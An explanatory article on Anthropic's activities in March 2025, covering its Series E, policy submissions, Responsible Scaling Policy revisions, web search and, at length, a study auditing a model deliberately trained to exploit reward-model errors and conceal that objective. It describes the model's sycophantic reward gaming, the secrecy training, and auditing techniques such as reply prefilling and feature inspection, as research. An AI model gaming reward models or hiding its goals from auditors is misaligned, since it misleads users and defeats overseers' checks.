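# Anthropic in March 2025: the Series E, the hidden-objective audit and circuit tracing

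## The company, the $3.5 billion round and web search

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then hold a conversation, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. In March 2025 the company raised $3.5 billion, advised the White House on AI policy, connected Claude to the web, revised its safety policy and published two research projects on what happens inside a model.

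Seven people from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They include the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Dario Amodei described the split in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The group had measured how models improve with more computation and data, and expected the trend to have large consequences for the economy and national security. By his account, OpenAI's leaders accepted the trend but did not take seriously enough the duty to build the technology safely. He declined to go into detail, and this is one side's version.

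Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its later stock market listing, gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

By March 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had committed more than $3 billion, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's newest products, then a few days old, were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could answer at once or first work through a problem step by step, and Claude Code, which let the model do programming work from a developer's command line.

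The main events of the month were these:

- **3 March:** Anthropic announced its Series E funding round.
- **6 March:** It sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan.
- **10 March:** Dario Amodei forecast how much code AI would soon write.
- **13 March:** Researchers published an audit of a model that they had trained to hide its objective.
- **20 March:** Claude gained web search.
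- **27 March:** Researchers published their work on circuit tracing, a method for following a model's internal steps.
- **31 March:** Version 2.1 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect.

### The Series E and the rounds after it

Lightspeed Venture Partners led the Series E and, according to VentureBeat, put in $1 billion of the $3.5 billion. Anthropic named Bessemer Venture Partners, Cisco Investments, D1 Capital Partners, Fidelity, General Catalyst, Jane Street, Menlo Ventures and Salesforce Ventures among the other investors. It planned to spend the money on new AI systems, computing capacity, international expansion, and research in "mechanistic interpretability and alignment", but did not say how it would divide the sum. Anthropic had first sought $2 billion and raised the target when investors showed strong interest, according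 to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025).

The round valued the company at $61.5 billion post-money, which includes the $3.5 billion of new investment. The valuation before the investment was $58 billion. The investors received about 5.7% of the company (3.5 ÷ 61.5).

The valuation was high relative to Anthropic's revenue. Young companies usually report run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. Press reports put Anthropic's at $1 billion at the end of 2024 and said it grew 30% over the next two months. VentureBeat calculated a valuation of roughly 58 times revenue, compared with 10 to 20 times for an ordinary software company. Its figure fits the $58 billion valuation and $1 billion of revenue. Using the post-money valuation and the later revenue gives a multiple of about 47.

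Anthropic's revenue then grew faster than its valuation. The company announced a Series F in September (Anthropic, 2025), a Series G the following February (Anthropic, 2026) and a Series H in May (Anthropic, 2026). The final columns of the table below allow a comparison with March 2025.

| Round | Date | Raised | Post-money valuation | Share sold | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
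| Series E | 3 March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | about $1.3 billion | about 47 |
| Series F | 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | over $5 billion | under 37 |
| Series G | 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | $14 billion | about 27 |
| Series H | 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | over $47 billion | under 21 |

A run-rate makes a fast-growing company's revenue look high because it projects the latest and best weeks over a full year. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing gives a firmer figure of $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, against $1.2 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. That implies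 second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year, so the run-rate Anthropic announced in May was about right.

Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Nolan attributes $72.4 billion of it to an accounting charge. The company had issued convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, and as the company's value rose, it had to record the rise in the notes' value as a cost. Its operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier. Its commitments to buy computing may prove a heavier burden. Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that they total $518 billion and that Anthropic cannot cancel most of them.

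The company went public in November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven suppliers and partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. The IPO was the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*; the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and traded near $95 that afternoon.

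At the offer price, the company was worth about 24 times what it had been worth in the Series E. Each share gained less, because every later round created new shares. The buyers did not gain control, because the seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board.

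### Web search

A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, called its training cutoff. It has no information about later events unless someone supplies it during a conversation. Claude's cutoff was October 2024, as Engadget noted in *Anthropic's Claude chatbot can now search the web too*, so by March 2025 it was likely to give poor answers about events of the previous five months.

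Web search supplies information the model lacks. When a question seems to call for it, the model writes a search query and composes its reply from the results a search engine returns. The reply includes citations that link to the pages it draws on, so the user can check them. Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) introduced the feature as a preview for paying users in the United States, who had to switch it on in their settings and use Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

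Claude gained web search later than ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on launch day in *Claude can now search the web* (2025). OpenAI had introduced search for paying ChatGPT users in the autumn of 2024 and opened it to everyone for free in February 2025.

Willison also ran into the limits of the feature when he asked Claude for his most recent piece of software. Claude found a blog post about Squadron, a mechanical automaton, and gave that as the answer. The page was real and recent, but Claude had misread it. A citation helps users catch this kind of error only if they follow the link.

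The launch post did not name the search engine. A day later, in *Anthropic Trust Center* (2025), Willison set out evidence that it was Brave Search, a smaller competitor of Google. On 19 March, Anthropic had added Brave to its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle its customers' data. When Claude searched for pelican facts, it cited the same ten results that Brave gave for the query. Willison also got Claude to reveal the technical definition of its search tool, which contained the name "BraveSearchParams".

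The arrangement seems to have lasted. Complete SEO's *Nearly nine in ten URLs Claude retrieves are in Brave's top 10* compared results for 1,481 queries in the summer of 2026 and found that 87.8% of the pages Claude retrieved were among Brave's first ten results, while 45.6% were among Google's. Complete SEO sells advice on search visibility, so this is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own list.

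Anthropic opened web search to outside developers on 7 May 2025 and to users worldwide on all its plans, including the free one, on 27 May.

### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March, about two weeks after Claude Code came out. He predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still decide what to build, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure, until AI systems took over those tasks too.

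Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all programmers, his prediction was wrong by a wide margin. In January 2026, four months after the longer deadline, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) cited a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

A more charitable reading is that the forecast applied only to Anthropic. A little over seven months after the forecast, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research judged even this version probably false in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, Redwood estimated that AI wrote around half of the lines merged into the company's shared code, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff, the head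 of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and then, when Benioff pressed him, that it held "on many teams".

Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if it included short scripts that are run once and thrown away. That is an outsider's estimate, but Anthropic's own later figures don't show that Amodei's prediction came true on time either. A spokesperson told Nolan in January 2026 that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%. In June it was 80% of production code, the code that runs in the company's products and systems, according to *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026). Amodei was right about the direction, but at Anthropic the change came within about a year rather than within six months.

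The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much work it has taken over. Redwood guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would get less than twice as much done, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), far below the share of code that it writes.

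### The research the round was to pay for

The two kinds of research Anthropic named in the Series E announcement, alignment and interpretability, both start from how developers make a chatbot. Developers first pretrain a model by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. The pretrained model can continue a document, but it needs a second, smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, to behave like an assistant.

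Part of this is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and mark the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to imitate these judgements by scoring answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, the chatbot can pick up habits that raise its score but that users would dislike.

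Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when models do not. Interpretability researchers look for the causes of a model's behaviour in its internal activity. Nobody specifies those causes in advance. Amodei told the Council, speaking of AI models, that "we grow them more than we build them".

Single units inside a model are hard to read, since one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features: patterns of activity across many units that often correspond to a concept people can recognise, such as a particular city. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild the model's activity *x* as a weighted sum of features:

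*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is the pattern for one feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activity and the use of many features at once, so most of the *f* values are zero. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature.

Both March research projects used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, fast model that Anthropic had released in autumn 2024. Researchers trained a version of it to pursue a hidden objective for the audit, and studied mainly the public version for circuit tracing.

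## What Anthropic asked of the US government and required of itself

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) replied with ten pages of recommendations on 6 March, three days after it announced the Series E. On 31 March it put into effect version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out what the company had to do before training or releasing a dangerous model. At that point Anthropic promised to do far more about the dangers of its models than it asked the government to require. By late 2026 it had loosened its promises and wanted binding law.

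### Six areas of advice

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, American or foreign, for dangers to national security. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, and to give testers access to classified computing systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would design the tests with the military and the intelligence agencies. To support this, Anthropic reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed worrying improvement in helping with parts of biological weapons development. R1, a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did not yet have such dangerous abilities, but it answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when they were worded with obvious malicious intent.

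On export controls, Anthropic asked the government to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for that market. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training but very good at generating text, which models do in huge quantities during reinforcement learning. To make smuggling harder, Anthropic also proposed lowering the limit on how many chips buyers in a middle tier of countries could order without a licence, which was just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. It also proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 American chips.

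Anthropic's requests on laboratory security followed from its requests on chips, because a thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would get the benefit of the restricted chips without buying any. Anthropic asked for classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for staff, and new NIST standards for protecting the computers that train and run models.

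Anthropic's largest request concerned energy. It projected that training a single leading model would draw about five gigawatts by 2027, and it proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by that year. To reach the target, it suggested faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines and the use of federal land.

Anthropic also urged the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to bring AI into it. It named tax processing and veterans' health care as places to start. To track AI's economic effects, it wanted the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its surveys of businesses and of how Americans spend their time. It also asked the White House to study how AI might change the tax base.

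Most of this advice would also help Anthropic's business. The company needs electricity, it sells Claude to government agencies, and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

### The forecast of "powerful AI"

Anthropic justified the urgency with a forecast. It told the White House that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a shorter version on its website, Anthropic was more definite and expected it in late 2026 or early 2027. It listed four properties:

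- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- the use of every interface available to a person doing digital work, including mouse, keyboard and web browser;
- the ability to work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where a good employee would;
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

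By December 2026, AI models fitted parts of this description. They mostly had the second property. Anthropic (2026) noted in February that they could browse the web, use computers, and write and run code. They had the first property in mathematics, but "most disciplines" is a much broader standard. They could work alone on long tasks, but Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development, which suggests that the model could not replace a capable employee in all areas of work. The fourth property is harder to judge because it also depends on robots and laboratory equipment.

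By June 2026, Dario Amodei's expectations had moved back a little. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the trend continued for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The website's date therefore looks slightly too early, but the range in the submission runs to the end of 2027 and could still prove right.

### Misuse, rivalry and accidents

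A commenter on Anthropic's post at LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, was disappointed that the recommendations were all about misuse and beating China. The commenter argued that AI could also cause harm by accident, and that preventing this would mean changing what companies build as well as testing it afterwards, much as carmakers install seatbelts and governments set speed limits.

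The objection is largely right, though three passages in the submission partly answer it. Anthropic said that the government should require developers to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. It wanted the administration to encourage companies to disclose more about how they develop and test models. It also asked for a study of the security measures that might be needed to keep control of "highly agentic" models, which act with little supervision. Only the study deals directly with a model that might escape control, and it is the last of eight items on laboratory security. Anthropic's own safety policy that month covered models with bad goals much more fully, so the company may have chosen the submission's themes to suit an administration that spoke of AI mainly in terms of American dominance.

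OpenAI's advice, published a week later, was friendlier to the industry. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) asked for relief from "overly burdensome" state laws, with a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, and for protection of the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Both companies wanted more infrastructure and more government use of AI.

### The Action Plan and Amodei's proposals for new laws

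The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. By Anthropic's account, the administration adopted much of the company's advice on energy permits and federal purchasing of AI. The administration also backed continued testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. It went further than Anthropic had asked on the risk of accidents by supporting research into interpretability and methods of controlling AI systems.

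Anthropic still wanted the government to block sales of the H20 chip to China. The plan endorsed export controls in principle, but the administration had just reversed its policy and decided to allow those sales. Anthropic argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, and it limits how fast a model can run. Anthropic also wanted a national rule requiring leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests. Until such a rule existed, it opposed attempts to stop states from passing their own.

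In June 2026, Amodei went well beyond disclosure and proposed regulating AI the way the United States regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have produced paperwork while missing the real dangers. He now considered the dangers clear enough, and pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much AI could help attackers break into computer systems. Anthropic (2026) published a framework that matched his proposal and added public spending to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)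 reported that Amodei wanted Congress to go further than President Trump's recent executive order on AI.

In November he extended the proposals from finished models to the process of building them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
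3. Evaluators must work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit must prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors.
5. Government and industry must control the overall pace of progress at the frontier.

The fourth is close to what the LessWrong commenter had asked for 20 months earlier. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

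Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei on state laws and liability but attacked his argument that a leading company can improve its competitors' safety practices by example. Mowshowitz replied that a company racing to stay in the lead also makes the others race, which is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are "woefully inadequate". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to an earlier version of the plan in September. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf's objection is stronger against voluntary measures than against the laws Amodei proposed in November.

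Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had welcomed the September plan, according to Karpf, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's ideas had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that to change when the Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House might resist.

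### How the Responsible Scaling Policy worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) consists of "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a Capability Threshold, Anthropic must apply stronger safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard. Each standard includes deployment safeguards against misuse of the model and security safeguards against theft of its weights.

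In March 2025 all of Anthropic's models were under ASL-2, which required the company to train them to refuse harmful requests, detect misuse automatically, and have enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. Under ASL-3, the safeguards against misuse had to withstand persistent attempts to get round them. Security had to protect the weights from criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, though not from a state that targeted Anthropic specifically. The company expected this level of security to take the work of 5–10% of its employees.

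Anthropic had to test a model thoroughly once its "effective compute" reached four times that of the last model tested this way, or after six months of improvements to fine-tuning and other techniques. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as additional computation. Testers had to use versions without the usual safety training, since a skilled user or someone who stole the model might bypass it. These tests measured what a model could do, whereas an alignment audit looks for undesired goals.

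Anthropic had to show that a model was well short of each threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. If the stronger safeguards were not ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave equal protection. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it could not train an equally capable model until its security met the standard. Anthropic made these decisions itself, through its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer.

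### What changed in version 2.1

Version 2.1 had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4 deployment and security |
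| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

Anthropic defined the new CBRN-4 threshold as enough help for a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to come close to matching the work of a world-class state bioweapons team.

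Anthropic also split its single threshold for AI research in two. The higher one rests on a calculation. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and early 2024 the computation used for the most advanced models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after the main training added a factor of 3. Together these give the yearly growth in effective compute:

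4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

A model would cross the AI R&D-5 threshold if two years of such growth took place in one year, an increase of 35², or about 1,200-fold. Anthropic rounded this to 1,000. It called the factor of 3 an informal estimate, and without that factor the threshold would be about 140-fold.

The third change was a promise to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time Anthropic upgraded its safeguards. This replaced a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in distinct levels. But the old promise had forced it to plan ahead, and the policy lacked planning, since two of the four thresholds called for ASL-4 safeguards that Anthropic had not yet specified.

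Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks but committed to keep testing for the relevant abilities. It said stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary because the same abilities also help defenders. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to weaken the safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, it would publicly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

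### ASL-3 and the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution against the model's use for CBRN weapons. Earlier that month, on 14 May, it had narrowed the standard. Under version 2.1, ASL-3 security did not have to withstand the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all employees under a state's control and all other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger was many users getting round the model's safeguards, and that a theft by one employee would hardly affect this danger. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month that it first had to meet it.

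On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower research threshold, AI R&D-4. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging work, although the policy did not yet require one.

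Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests:** Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests could not show that it was high either, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Such evidence did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.
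- **Politics:** Governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.
- **Cost and feasibility:** The higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic thought the old policy had done some good. It had pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

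The rewrite separates what Anthropic promises to do regardless of its competitors from what it only recommends for the whole industry. It replaces many fixed requirements with safety goals, which the company describes as nonbinding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

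The argument has some force, but accepting it means dropping the old commitment where it would matter most. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have good safeguards. In a close race against a careless competitor, the case Anthropic says it wants to prepare for, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Karpf's doubts about self-regulation apply here too, since Anthropic could give up its commitment with its own board's approval.

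Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board demand outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, still current in mid-November, reduced guaranteed access to the unredacted reports from all regular staff to at least 200 employees.

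Version 3.4 also set a much higher threshold for automated research than the one Anthropic had struggled to rule out in February. A model now crosses it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by helping to double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to cause further acceleration. Misaligned goals have a separate threshold, which depends on how much a company relies on its AI systems and what those systems can access. Anthropic expects to be able to argue that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but does not guarantee that it can, because future models may learn to detect and manipulate the tests.

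## The audit of a model trained to hide its objective

Developers mostly judge a model by its behaviour. But a model may give good answers because it pursues the goals its developers intended, or because good answers serve some other goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, compared the second, more worrying case to a corporate spy who does the job well while secretly seeking power. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic used the example of King Lear, two of whose daughters understood how he was testing their love and told him what he wanted to hear.

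In a paper published on 13 March 2025, researchers tested whether an alignment audit, a systematic investigation of a seemingly well-behaved model, could reveal whether the model pursues undesired objectives. Grading an audit requires knowing the right answer, so they trained a model to have a particular hidden objective. They then gave it to four teams who did not know what the objective was.

### Building the model

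The objective was RM-sycophancy, which means doing whatever the model believes reward models (RMs) score highly, even when it knows users would not want it. Marks and colleagues thought this could arise in practice, because a chatbot that learned about reward models' mistakes from its training text might start aiming for the score itself.

An RM-sycophant adds chocolate to recipes because it has information that reward models score chocolate highly, and it will pick up other behaviours as soon as it learns that reward models score those highly too. A chatbot with an ordinary bad habit may add chocolate just because training happened to reward it, without picking up anything else as a result.

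The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make. One was to give recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, however inappropriate. Another was to penalise health advice that told people to see a doctor. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three stages:

1. **Teaching the errors:** Another Claude model wrote 522,670 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered the errors. In one, a food blogger discussed the finding about chocolate. After training on these documents, the model assigned 90% probability to the correct answers in a test on the invented facts, up from 42%, but it hardly acted on them.
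2. **Rewarding their use:** The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers that exploited 47 of the errors, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for exploiting them. They held out the other five and tried to remove every example in which those could apply.
3. **Training it not to admit this:** The model still often gave away its objective under questioning. The researchers therefore added conversations designed to draw the objective out and heavily penalised any answer that mentioned it. On new questions of this kind, the share of answers that discussed the errors fell from 39% to 3%.

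An auditor who asked the finished model why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe might hear that chocolate adds depth of flavour.

### Evidence for a general objective

The chocolate alone proves little, because training rewarded it directly. The five held-out errors are more informative. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to poems that end with extra verses about the writing of the poem. The model was trained on this claim, but the researchers had not set out to reward it for writing such verses. The 52 behaviours have only one thing in common, which is that reward models favour them according to the documents. If rewarding 47 of them makes the other five more common, the model has probably learned to seek high scores from reward models in general.

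Marks and colleagues calculated how often the model exploited each error when it had the chance. The starting rates are above zero because even an ordinary chatbot sometimes puts chocolate in a recipe.

| Stage | 47 rewarded errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

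The researchers also trained a version without the documents. Its rate for the held-out errors reached only 20%, so most of the rise to 45% depended on what the model had learned from the documents.

A manual check found that a few of the fine-tuning examples exploited held-out errors by mistake, and the documents may have made it easier for the model to learn from them. To test this, the researchers trained another version that skipped those examples and went straight to reinforcement learning. That version also began to exploit the held-out errors more often, so the faulty examples may explain part of the result but probably not all of it.

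A further test used errors described only in the model's prompt. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favoured, for example, unnecessary blocks of computer code. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer contained such a block. To rule out suggestibility, they compared the results with those from articles that attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. The original model showed almost no difference between reward models and the other groups, but the difference grew as the researchers trained the model to exploit errors. This evidence is weaker because the difference also grew somewhat in the version trained without the documents, and Marks and colleagues could not explain why.

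The model still did not exploit the held-out errors in most cases where it could have. RM-sycophancy was one of its objectives, alongside ordinary ones such as answering the question.

### The blind game

Three teams of Anthropic researchers received the model's weights and samples of its training data. A fourth team, from outside the company, could only send the model text and read its replies. The plan was to let the teams explore for about a day and then show them one strange behaviour, the verses about writing the poem. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting known reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors.

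Only about 450 of the 4.5 million passages of pretraining text in the training data, or 0.01%, came from the invented documents. Finding these was the breakthrough, because a team could then read about the other errors or ask the model to list them. The table gives the hours up to that discovery.

| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data; sparse autoencoders allowed | 1.5 | 1.5 | Succeeded |
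| 2 | Weights and data; sparse autoencoders allowed | 11 | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Weights and data; no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 14 | More than 70 | Failed |

One of Team 1's four members found the documents alone, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). This researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked through the features that became active. After almost 200 of them, the researcher found one that responded most strongly to passages about reward-model errors. Those passages came from the invented documents.

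**Team 2** first chatted with the model and listed its oddities. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and examined similar features. One of these led to training examples in which the researchers had accidentally left traces of how they made the data. The team used these traces to get more information from the model. It then put everything it had found into one prompt and found that a feature for reward-model errors was among the most active.

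**Team 3** wrote the opening words of the model's replies so that the model would continue as though disclosing a secret. Among hundreds of samples, the team noticed mentions of reward models and an Oxford study, which it could search for in the data. Just before it did so, it found the documents by luck when it searched for a fictional name. The model that wrote the documents had reused the same names.

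**Team 4** found fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never identified their cause, but it noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Marks and colleagues think the team could have succeeded, since Team 3 had learned of the Oxford study through conversation alone. A commenter on Anthropic's post doubted that Team 4 was as skilled as professionals who bypass chatbots' safeguards.

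The three wins out of four make the audit look more reliable than it was. Teams 1 and 2 were one team until the organisers split it on the first day, after a member in New York found the documents before most colleagues in California were awake. Another researcher had earlier tried the game on a prototype, with the same access as these teams, and failed after nine hours.

### Whether interpretability won the game

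After the game, Marks and colleagues compared eight auditing methods. They fall into three kinds:

- **Searching the training data:** An auditor can look for exact words or use semantic search, which ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to a query.
- **Questioning the model:** These "black-box" methods need only the model's output. Writing the start of its reply led it to mention reward models or RLHF in 11% of samples, although the researchers had trained it to resist this. Others relied on the fact that the secrecy training covered only what the model wrote as the assistant. When it wrote the user's side of the conversation as well, the imagined user revealed the errors in 1.2% of samples. When it completed a description of the assistant in the third person, the figure was 11.4%.
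- **Examining its internal activity:** These "white-box" methods include looking at active features and changing a feature to see how the output responds. Adding random noise to the model's activity barely helped, exposing the secret less than 1% of the time.

Team 1's win may not show that interpretability extracted something the model was concealing. The SAE might only have matched a sentence about badly behaved AI to documents on the same subject. Marks and colleagues later typed the same sentence into a semantic search that used a small, separate language model, and one of the invented documents came 20th in the results. This search had no access to the audited model, so it could not have extracted anything from it.

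The two methods give different results in the chocolate example. Searching the training data with a suspicious recipe returns other recipes, but while the model writes that recipe, features for reward-model errors are active alongside those for cooking. Two features for reward-model errors were also active more than 90% of the time at the point where the assistant's reply begins, even when the question was ordinary, a pattern that a search of the data could not have found.

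These results suggest that SAEs can reveal knowledge that a model does not disclose. They do not show that SAEs would help a real auditor, because the researchers already knew the answer when they ran the comparison and used better SAEs than the teams had. Changing the features affected the model's behaviours, which suggests that the features help cause those behaviours. But sometimes the change had the opposite of the expected effect. Strengthening a feature for reward-model errors, for example, could make the model less likely to exploit one. Marks and colleagues could not explain this and concluded that more blind games were needed.

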